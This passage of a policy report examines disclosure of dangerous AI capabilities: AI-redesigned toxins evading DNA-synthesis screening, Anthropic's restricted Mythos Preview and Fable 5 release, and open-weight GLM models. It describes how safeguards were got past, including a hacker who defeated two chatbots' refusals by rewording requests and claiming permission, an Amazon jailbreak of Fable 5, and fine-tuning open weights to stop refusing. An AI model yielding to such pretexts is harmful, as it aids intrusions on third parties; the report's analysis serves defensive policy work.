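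These arguments largely concern different information. Users need to know that a serious flaw exists, which models have it and what the developer has done about it, while attackers need the method. A deadline can apply to the facts that users need while the method stays private, and the narrower non-disclosure agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would allow this. This is probably the best rule for a dangerous flaw without a fix, but the method may not stay private for long. After Kaminsky's announcement, the details of the DNS flaw stayed secret for only 13 days. Someone looking for a jailbreak can test each guess on a public chatbot within seconds, so an announcement would have to reveal very little about the method. Outsiders could not then check the claim themselves, so the finder would need an independent reviewer to confirm it before the deadline.

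## DNA-synthesis screening: AI-designed proteins and a software patch

In autumn 2023 two Microsoft scientists found that freely available AI models could redesign a toxic protein so that the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order would no longer recognise it. The software's developers had a first patch ready within about two weeks. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and 11 colleagues, several of them from the DNA industry, published the full study in the journal *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

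### How suppliers check an order

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order largely determines its shape and function. Cells read that order from DNA. A researcher who has designed a protein on a computer usually pays a DNA synthesis company to make the DNA that encodes it, which arrives within days.

Many of these companies check both the customer and the order. Their software compares the requested sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens, and flags close matches. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience, said on a Microsoft podcast that the industry has accepted this responsibility since at least 2010. Suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) that year, and it now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

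Protein-design models weaken DNA-synthesis screening because they can propose a sequence that looks unfamiliar but should fold into nearly the same shape as a known protein. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, and the team called its work the Paraphrase Project.

### Who heard first

Horvitz wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and Wittmann used open-source models to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin, entirely on a computer. They then asked the heads of two large DNA suppliers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, whether their screening software would catch the variants. Up to 100 percent of them passed, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

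The two scientists also showed their paper to a few trusted contacts, including White House officials. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) reports that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought the paper to the workshop and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

Horvitz asked Microsoft's security division how it handles zero-day flaws. On its advice, he set up a group modelled on a computer emergency response team, the first of which was CERT/CC. The group brought together people who understood the threat and people who could repair the software, and kept the flaw private while they worked. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* calls the comparison with a zero-day imperfect because nobody was repairing an active breach. But the people who fixed the DNS flaw in 2008 were not repairing an active breach either, as far as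 they knew.

Jake Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies writes screening software, asked whom the group could safely tell. The group decided to include anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, since such a person could learn the same things without being told.

### What the patch changed

Wittmann recalls that all the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. But the developers had written it for ricin, and it might have failed on other toxins, just as a block on one jailbreak can miss a reworded version. The team therefore extended the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and 10 viral proteins). Three open-source models produced 76,080 variants, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The team used another AI model to predict each variant's shape and judged the screening software mainly on the variants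 that seemed most likely to work.

Four developers of screening software took part. Their programs flagged nearly all 72 proteins in their natural form but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Results varied widely between programs. One missed more than 75 percent of the potential toxins, according to the *Science* news story reposted by Event Frontier. After the patches, the programs missed about 3 percent.

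The remaining 3 percent failure rate is harder to exploit than the same rate would be in a chatbot, because a buyer of DNA cannot tell in advance which variants will pass, and every flagged order draws the supplier's attention to the buyer.

### Two years from discovery to full publication

| Date | Event | Who knew of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Horvitz and Wittmann find the flaw, and developers write a first patch | Two suppliers, software developers and a few officials |
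| About July 2024 | The team sends details and improved patches to suppliers through the IGSC | Suppliers in the IGSC |
| December 2024 | The team posts a preprint without the most sensitive details | The public |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes a fuller paper | The public, with some data reserved for approved researchers |

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes a "two-year confidential project" that included ten months of work with partners. The flaw itself was secret for only about 14 months, until the preprint appeared. Wittmann says the team wrote and expanded its first paper within a few months, then spent at least a year and a half deciding what to publish.

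Nobody had set a deadline, and the suppliers did not need one to make them act. Diggans describes his first reaction as gratitude. But the design models were public, so anyone with the right training could have found the same weakness. Suppliers outside the small group did not know about it until July 2024. Under a 45-day limit like the one CERT/CC adopted in 2000, they would have learned of it much sooner, though perhaps before the team knew whether its patches worked on anything but ricin. The slow argument over publication is harder to defend. Tessa Alexanian, another of the study's authors, said of it, "Let's do it faster next time."

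### Who may see the data

The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others thought such information should never be shared. According to *The Tech*, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

The authors then asked, for each piece of information, whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier than starting from the public design models. They judged that much of what they had left out of the preprint would not, and included it in the final paper. They withheld the redesigned sequences, the code that generated them, and the record of which ones the software had flagged.

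The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to this material and sorts it into tiers by how much it could help an attacker. Researchers requesting access must give their identity, institution and purpose. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. IBBIS tells rejected applicants its reasons and invites them to reply. It can release the data publicly if the risk subsides, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme indefinitely. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed such an arrangement.

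This improves on OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, when OpenAI chose its own partners and could veto their publications. But IBBIS is not wholly independent of the study. Alexanian is IBBIS's technical lead, and the company that led the research funds its work on the programme.

### Why there was something to patch

The case largely met the six conditions for software disclosure, except that there was no deadline. The failure was easy to measure because anyone with the sequences and the software could count how many were flagged before and after a repair. A few developers wrote the software, and the team could reach many of the software's users at once through the IGSC.

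These advantages existed because a protein design cannot poison anyone until somebody makes the protein, and most people who want to make it must first buy DNA. Shevlane and Dafoe had placed pathogen research among the riskiest kinds to publish, but here defenders could strengthen the screening of DNA orders, which they already controlled. GPT-2's text, by contrast, could reach readers without passing through a supplier.

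The design models themselves stayed as they were. People had already downloaded them, so withdrawing them would have achieved little, and researchers were using them to develop medicines.

### Untested proteins

No one made any of the 76,080 variants in a laboratory. The team relied on predicted shapes, and a protein with the right shape may still not work. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid them (Michigan Public, *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, 2025).

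In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) redesigned and tested harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. The new versions had predicted shapes close to the originals but did not necessarily keep their activity. The researchers concluded that the design tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped screening. The original danger was therefore probably smaller than the miss rates suggest. Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans worked on both studies, but that is not a strong reason to doubt the second, since its result makes their earlier discovery look less serious.

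A sequence that works on paper is still far from a weapon. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that producing enough of a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Diggans said that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. This is reassuring about crude attempts, but the figure excludes orders that the software failed to recognise or that went to a less careful supplier.

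### Suppliers that do not screen

A patch improves screening only at the suppliers that install it, and screening has been voluntary. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a paper from July 2026, describes adoption of screening as still limited and cost as a major barrier. Some laboratories can also avoid suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine.

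IFP's June 2026 report *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80 percent of commercial suppliers must screen before the risk falls meaningfully. It argues that screening can work without covering every supplier as long as attackers do not know which ones do not screen. This rules out the usual pressure of publicly naming suppliers that do not screen, because attackers could use the list to decide where to buy DNA.

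Pressure can come from the government instead. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and NIST will test it by simulating attacks. Benchtop machines must generally run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

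The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, calls on Congress to close this gap by combining two pending bills. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep their access to American customers.

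### Before the next design model

The design tools tested in the *Science* paper were two years old by the time it appeared. Diggans wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. The team published a follow-up in July 2026. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) gave the four patched programs a harder test, using only short pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two of the programs did well without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both improved.

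Wittmann and colleagues concluded that the patched programs are effective against the design tools now in wide use. They also warned that the programs would fail against a model able to design working proteins with almost no resemblance to natural ones. Screening software would then have to predict what a sequence does, and no program that does this is ready for use. *Beyond sequence similarity*, a paper from May 2026, proposes developing such programs for toxins first, because toxins are the easiest case.

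The developer of a new design model could therefore give it before release to the makers of screening software, who would generate test variants, measure how many their programs miss and patch the programs if necessary. Alexanian wants IBBIS to help arrange such advance notice. The first ricin patch took a week or two and the wider testing took months, so the delay need not be long if patching the existing screening method is enough. If it is not, the developer would be waiting for a new kind of software with no completion date. The November policy does not settle the matter, because it regulates buyers and suppliers of DNA, not developers of design models.

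Restricting access to the models is another option. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes stricter conditions of access for riskier tools. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also favour checking users' identities, in a system based on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. They think filters on a model's requests or answers are poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. Wittmann also prefers safeguards around the models to safeguards inside them, since the same ability can be used to design both medicines and toxins. Identity checks are practical for a model that runs on its developer's computers, but a developer that publishes the weights can check people only before they download the model.

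Google DeepMind has tried marking the designs themselves with SynthID Bio, which NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* described in September 2026. SynthID Bio hides a pattern in a protein sequence without impairing the protein's function, and a DNA supplier with the right key can detect it. The mark can reassure a supplier that an unfamiliar sequence came from a tool with safeguards. A supplier can infer much less from a missing mark, because people can still run the open models that Horvitz and Wittmann used in 2023, which don't leave one.

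## Claude Mythos Preview: access for defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits for them. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that could repair the software. The developer of a new protein-design model could similarly give it first to the people who screen DNA orders.

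### The April decision

The first partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, and ten companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Both groups would look for flaws in their own systems and in free software that others rely on. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for this use and a public report within 90 days. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

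Anthropic's staff had already used the model for several weeks and found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all of these by the time Anthropic described them.

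Anthropic also measured how often the model could write a working exploit for flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, had already fixed. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The programmer Simon Willison quotes these results in an article from the day of the announcement (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

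Anthropic withheld the model because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous uses. It planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first and eventually offer models this capable to everyone.

### What a head start can do

A capable model makes software flaws much easier to find. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone at once, an attacker could have used a flaw on the day the model found it, before the software's maker could write a patch, test it and get people to install it. Early access lets makers do this work before attackers have similar tools.

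The advantage is temporary. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Anthropic had a stronger reason to share Mythos Preview with outsiders than OpenAI had to share GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's partners could study the danger but not remove it, whereas Mozilla could repair Firefox. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades.

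### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Much of the internet depends on these projects, and volunteers maintain many of them. By 22 May the results were as follows.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Suspected flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
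| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked flaws that were real and as serious as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They found that few of the model's findings were false, but that its severity ratings were often too high. Some of the 530 reported flaws are not among the 1,587 confirmed as real, because some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its findings unchecked. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

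Anthropic gave three reasons for the low patch count. Many reports were recent, and its disclosure policy normally allows 90 days before publication. It had probably missed some patches, since maintainers do not always announce them. It also conceded that its reports were adding to the workload of already overworked maintainers.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

In Christey and Wysopal's terms, the model had sped up discovery, but validation and resolution still depended on people. A security firm first reproduces the flaw and judges its severity. Somebody then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer has to understand the report, then design, test and release a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.

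Maintainers were also receiving reports from other people using AI to look for flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer project curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on them. Many of the reports were good, so he could not ignore them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies that repaired their own code moved faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that uses a publicly available model to search for flaws, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the repair. A company can assign its own engineers, but an outsider who finds a flaw has to wait for a volunteer to fix it.

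Later figures make the first of Anthropic's three reasons less convincing. Alan Coopersmith, an Oracle engineer, copied the May totals to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November. Both sets of totals cover flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
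| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws had doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about 40 percent of those flaws in more than five months. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can miss patches and later removed many duplicate reports from its totals. But the 90-day window no longer explains why so many reported flaws have no known patch.

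The other stages had also fallen behind. By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws, and the security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. They judged 94.2 percent of those to be real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet had the capacity to report many of the confirmed flaws.

A publication deadline does little to solve this problem, because a volunteer who already has more reports than they can handle cannot work faster to meet it. Publishing overdue flaws on schedule would then mainly help attackers. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and distributing the patches. It was also discussing with outside groups how to review and patch many more open-source flaws.

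### How far outsiders can check the figures

In June, Bruce Schneier, the security writer who had defended full disclosure in 2001, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost nothing had been patched (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also found something odd in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

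Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. As a partial substitute, it publishes a cryptographic hash for each flaw, a string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work back from the hash to the description, but changing even one letter would give a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the same.

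A hash proves only that the description existed by the time the hash appeared. It does not prove that the description is correct, that the flaw is serious, or that Anthropic found the flaw on a particular date. The dates listed beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the dates the hashes appeared.

About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared the list of hashes with Anthropic's other figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the list showed only 202. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the list showed as patched. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3 percent those ratings. In 18 cases, somebody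 had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has some interest in finding fault with a free list. But Garrity's severity figures are consistent with Anthropic's own finding that many flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. The 18 earlier patches also show a problem with the backlog, since other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic held its reports. Garrity nonetheless considers tools like Mythos Preview very useful for discovering flaws.

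### The expansion and the public version

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the industries the company wanted to cover better. Anthropic chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

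One week later, Anthropic launched two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed, and only vetted partners could use it.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of filters. When one flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The filters also screen for attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into a rival model. Anthropic set them to catch many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. They intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

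Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic did not expect to stop every jailbreak, but hoped to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it could detect them before anyone used them widely.

The release is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had written a week earlier. On 2 June it said that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It may have finished its tests in between, and it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch. But neither announcement gave a measurable standard that the safeguards had to meet, so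 outsiders could not tell what had changed.

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 before the repairs were finished. Eighteen days before the launch, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported in open-source software. The launch would make those flaws no easier to attack as long as Fable 5's filters worked, but if the filters failed, attackers would have a powerful new tool while most of the known flaws were still unpatched.

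### The Commerce Department's order

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

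The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

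On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X and wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Mythos 5 remained more restricted, and Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its other partners would regain access.

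In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capabilities.

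Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models it had tested, and others could repeat the comparison. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government has not made its evidence public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it had a better reason for the order.

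The Commerce Department, unlike outside testers, could compel Anthropic to act, and a repair followed within weeks. But the department acted in secret and on a disputed reading of the law. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export controls, which normally govern transfers of sensitive technology, to restrict the mere use of a model. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had made it for.

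Anthropic responded by proposing a common scale for jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much effort they require and how easily others could find them. The Amazon jailbreak would probably score low on the first measure. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

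### Whether Anthropic overstated the danger

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, dismissed the reaction to Mythos Preview as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. He argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many security tests, and that its release had not led to a disaster.

In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. The evidence differs for each.

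To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen security tests into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, though the lead could be anywhere from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

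The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 percent above the 2025 average. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this result does not settle the question.

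The case of curl supports the sceptics, as it suggests that Mythos Preview may add little when software has already been well examined. Programmers had checked curl's code many times, sometimes with other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five problems, but only one proved to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found better or more advanced flaws than earlier tools had.

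Skill at writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is one reason Mythos Preview produces fewer false reports, which saves reviewers time. AISI's tests support the more cautious view of the danger. AISI found that Mythos Preview could exploit weakly secured systems, but it had not yet tested the model against networks whose defenders were watching for an attack.

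Schneier's claim that Mythos Preview is no better at finding flaws may therefore be nearly right, but Anthropic's main reason for restricting it was sound, because attackers need exploits and Mythos Preview wrote them much better than any model on the market. Seven months is also a rough estimate of the time the restriction could gain, since other developers would have caught up around November 2026 if they had kept to the earlier trend.

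### Who was protected, and who chose

By early June, about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview or permission to get it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best security tools, but a small hospital or a programmer with one popular project had to work without Mythos Preview.

Outsiders still benefited when a partner repaired software they used. A patch to Linux, for example, protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic also gave other companies' security teams some of the methods its partners had developed, for use with public models. Willison, who was not a partner, considered the restriction a reasonable trade-off because it would give trusted teams more time. On 6 October Anthropic opened a wider programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable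 models. The original partners moved to the Specialized Access level.

This answers part of the objection, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. Its first named partners were large American organisations, several of them its customers, suppliers or competitors. It is sensible to choose organisations whose software the most people depend on, and the June expansion applied that rule more widely. Still, a private company was deciding which hospitals, banks and power companies would be better protected, though nobody had given it that task. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually run such work. But public control would not guarantee a fairer choice. When the Commerce Department took charge of access in June, it excluded every foreign defender and then readmitted a group of American organisations first.

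Each additional partner also makes the restriction harder to enforce, because unauthorised users can gain access through the partner's employees or suppliers. Vetting the partner alone is therefore not enough. Unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview through a contractor. Anthropic required the organisations in the June expansion to meet its security standards before they received access. Because it kept the model's weights private, it could also cut off misused accounts.

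Anthropic also stood to gain from the attention. Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it, although he thought the caution was justified in this case. Most of what Anthropic gave its partners was credit for its own product, which they would have to pay for once the credit ran out. By the time Fable 5 appeared, the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

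These interests are a reason to check the claims, and some people did. Willison traced the OpenBSD repair to a patch of 25 March and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. The repairs are real whatever Anthropic's motives were. Its commercial interest matters more for claims that nobody outside the company can test, such as how severe the unpublished flaws are or when its safeguards became good enough.

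### OpenAI's models

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available while Anthropic was restricting Mythos Preview. The two models were similar enough in ability to weaken any claim that Anthropic alone was keeping such tools from attackers. In February, AISI estimated that the length of security tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models then substantially exceeded that trend. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that GPT-5.5 was still clearly worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so its uneventful release does not prove that releasing Mythos Preview would have been safe.

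OpenAI also supported defensive work through a programme called Daybreak, and it offered vetted users models adapted for cybersecurity. Both companies therefore ended up offering a filtered model to the public and a less restricted one to approved defenders. OpenAI paused work on a later model, GPT-6 Astra, in August 2026 and then released it with safeguards.

### The November pause

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused public releases of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one new model while it strengthened its monitoring.

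In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that this delay of at least six weeks did not affect the models already on sale. The release pause is separate and depends on the filters.

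Amodei called the delays costly. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the pause to do much harm. This suggests that a developer can sometimes delay a release without much harm to itself, which weakens the usual argument that competition makes waiting impossible. The rise in the share price does not show that the pause was insincere.

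In 2008, Kaminsky's group kept a DNS flaw secret until vendors had a patch. Project Glasswing still does this for individual software flaws, but decisions to release models have depended on safeguards instead. Anthropic released Fable 5 because it judged the model's safeguards sufficient, although most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched. The Commerce Department lifted its order after Anthropic added a filter. The November pause will also end when Anthropic is satisfied with its filters, whether or not maintainers have caught up on repairs.

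Waiting for a safeguard is easier than waiting for patches in one respect, because the developer can build it without depending on thousands of maintainers. But it is harder to know when a safeguard is ready. A maintainer can check a patch by rerunning the exploit, while testers can show only that they have not yet found a way around a filter. A filter that is adequate for one model may also be too weak for the next. In June Anthropic considered its filters good enough for Fable 5, but by November it did not consider them good enough for its newer models.

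Once a user has installed a patch, the flaw is closed to every attacker, including those with another company's model or no model, whereas Anthropic's filters can stop misuse only of Anthropic's models. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known patch, and an attacker with an equally capable model from another developer could look for any of them.

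## GLM-5.3: a short delay before weights that cannot be recalled

Anthropic can filter requests to its models because they run on computers it controls. It can also ban an account or, as it did in June 2026, shut a model off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters, gives up these powers. People can run their own copies, and the developer cannot see how they use them or install fixes. They can also train a copy further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer has to make any change before publication if it is to reach every copy.

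In 2022, the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days into a staged release. The company could not retrieve the copies, so the remaining stages could no longer limit who had the model.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu AI, intended from the start to publish the weights of its model GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it announced that it would first withhold them for two weeks because the model had become very good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

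### GLM-5.2 and the argument that withholding was pointless

Z.ai had published the weights of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June, four days after the US government's order took Anthropic's two newest models offline. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2's skill at cyberattacks similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of leading American models.

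Some security specialists thought this mattered more than Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe pointed out that a criminal could run GLM-5.2 on eight high-end processors in a warehouse, with no developer watching. He thought it should be trivial to train the model to agree to any request, and he expected an underground market in access to such models.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle". His main example was a hacker in Addis Ababa who had used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker carelessly edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from, and his instructions were often vague, but the models worked out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach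 of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request, insisted that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Uren thought a free model could now do the same work, and he wanted governments to focus on securing computer systems instead of keeping models from criminals.

The example is good evidence that ordinary hacking does not require the best models, and that the safeguards on those two closed models were weak. It provides little evidence about writing complete exploits for well-defended software, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 matched, had almost never managed this in Anthropic's tests on Firefox. Uren accepted that attackers could not yet hand a whole campaign to an open model. Securing computer systems also takes time, so his own policy would benefit from even a short delay.

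### How far open models trail closed ones

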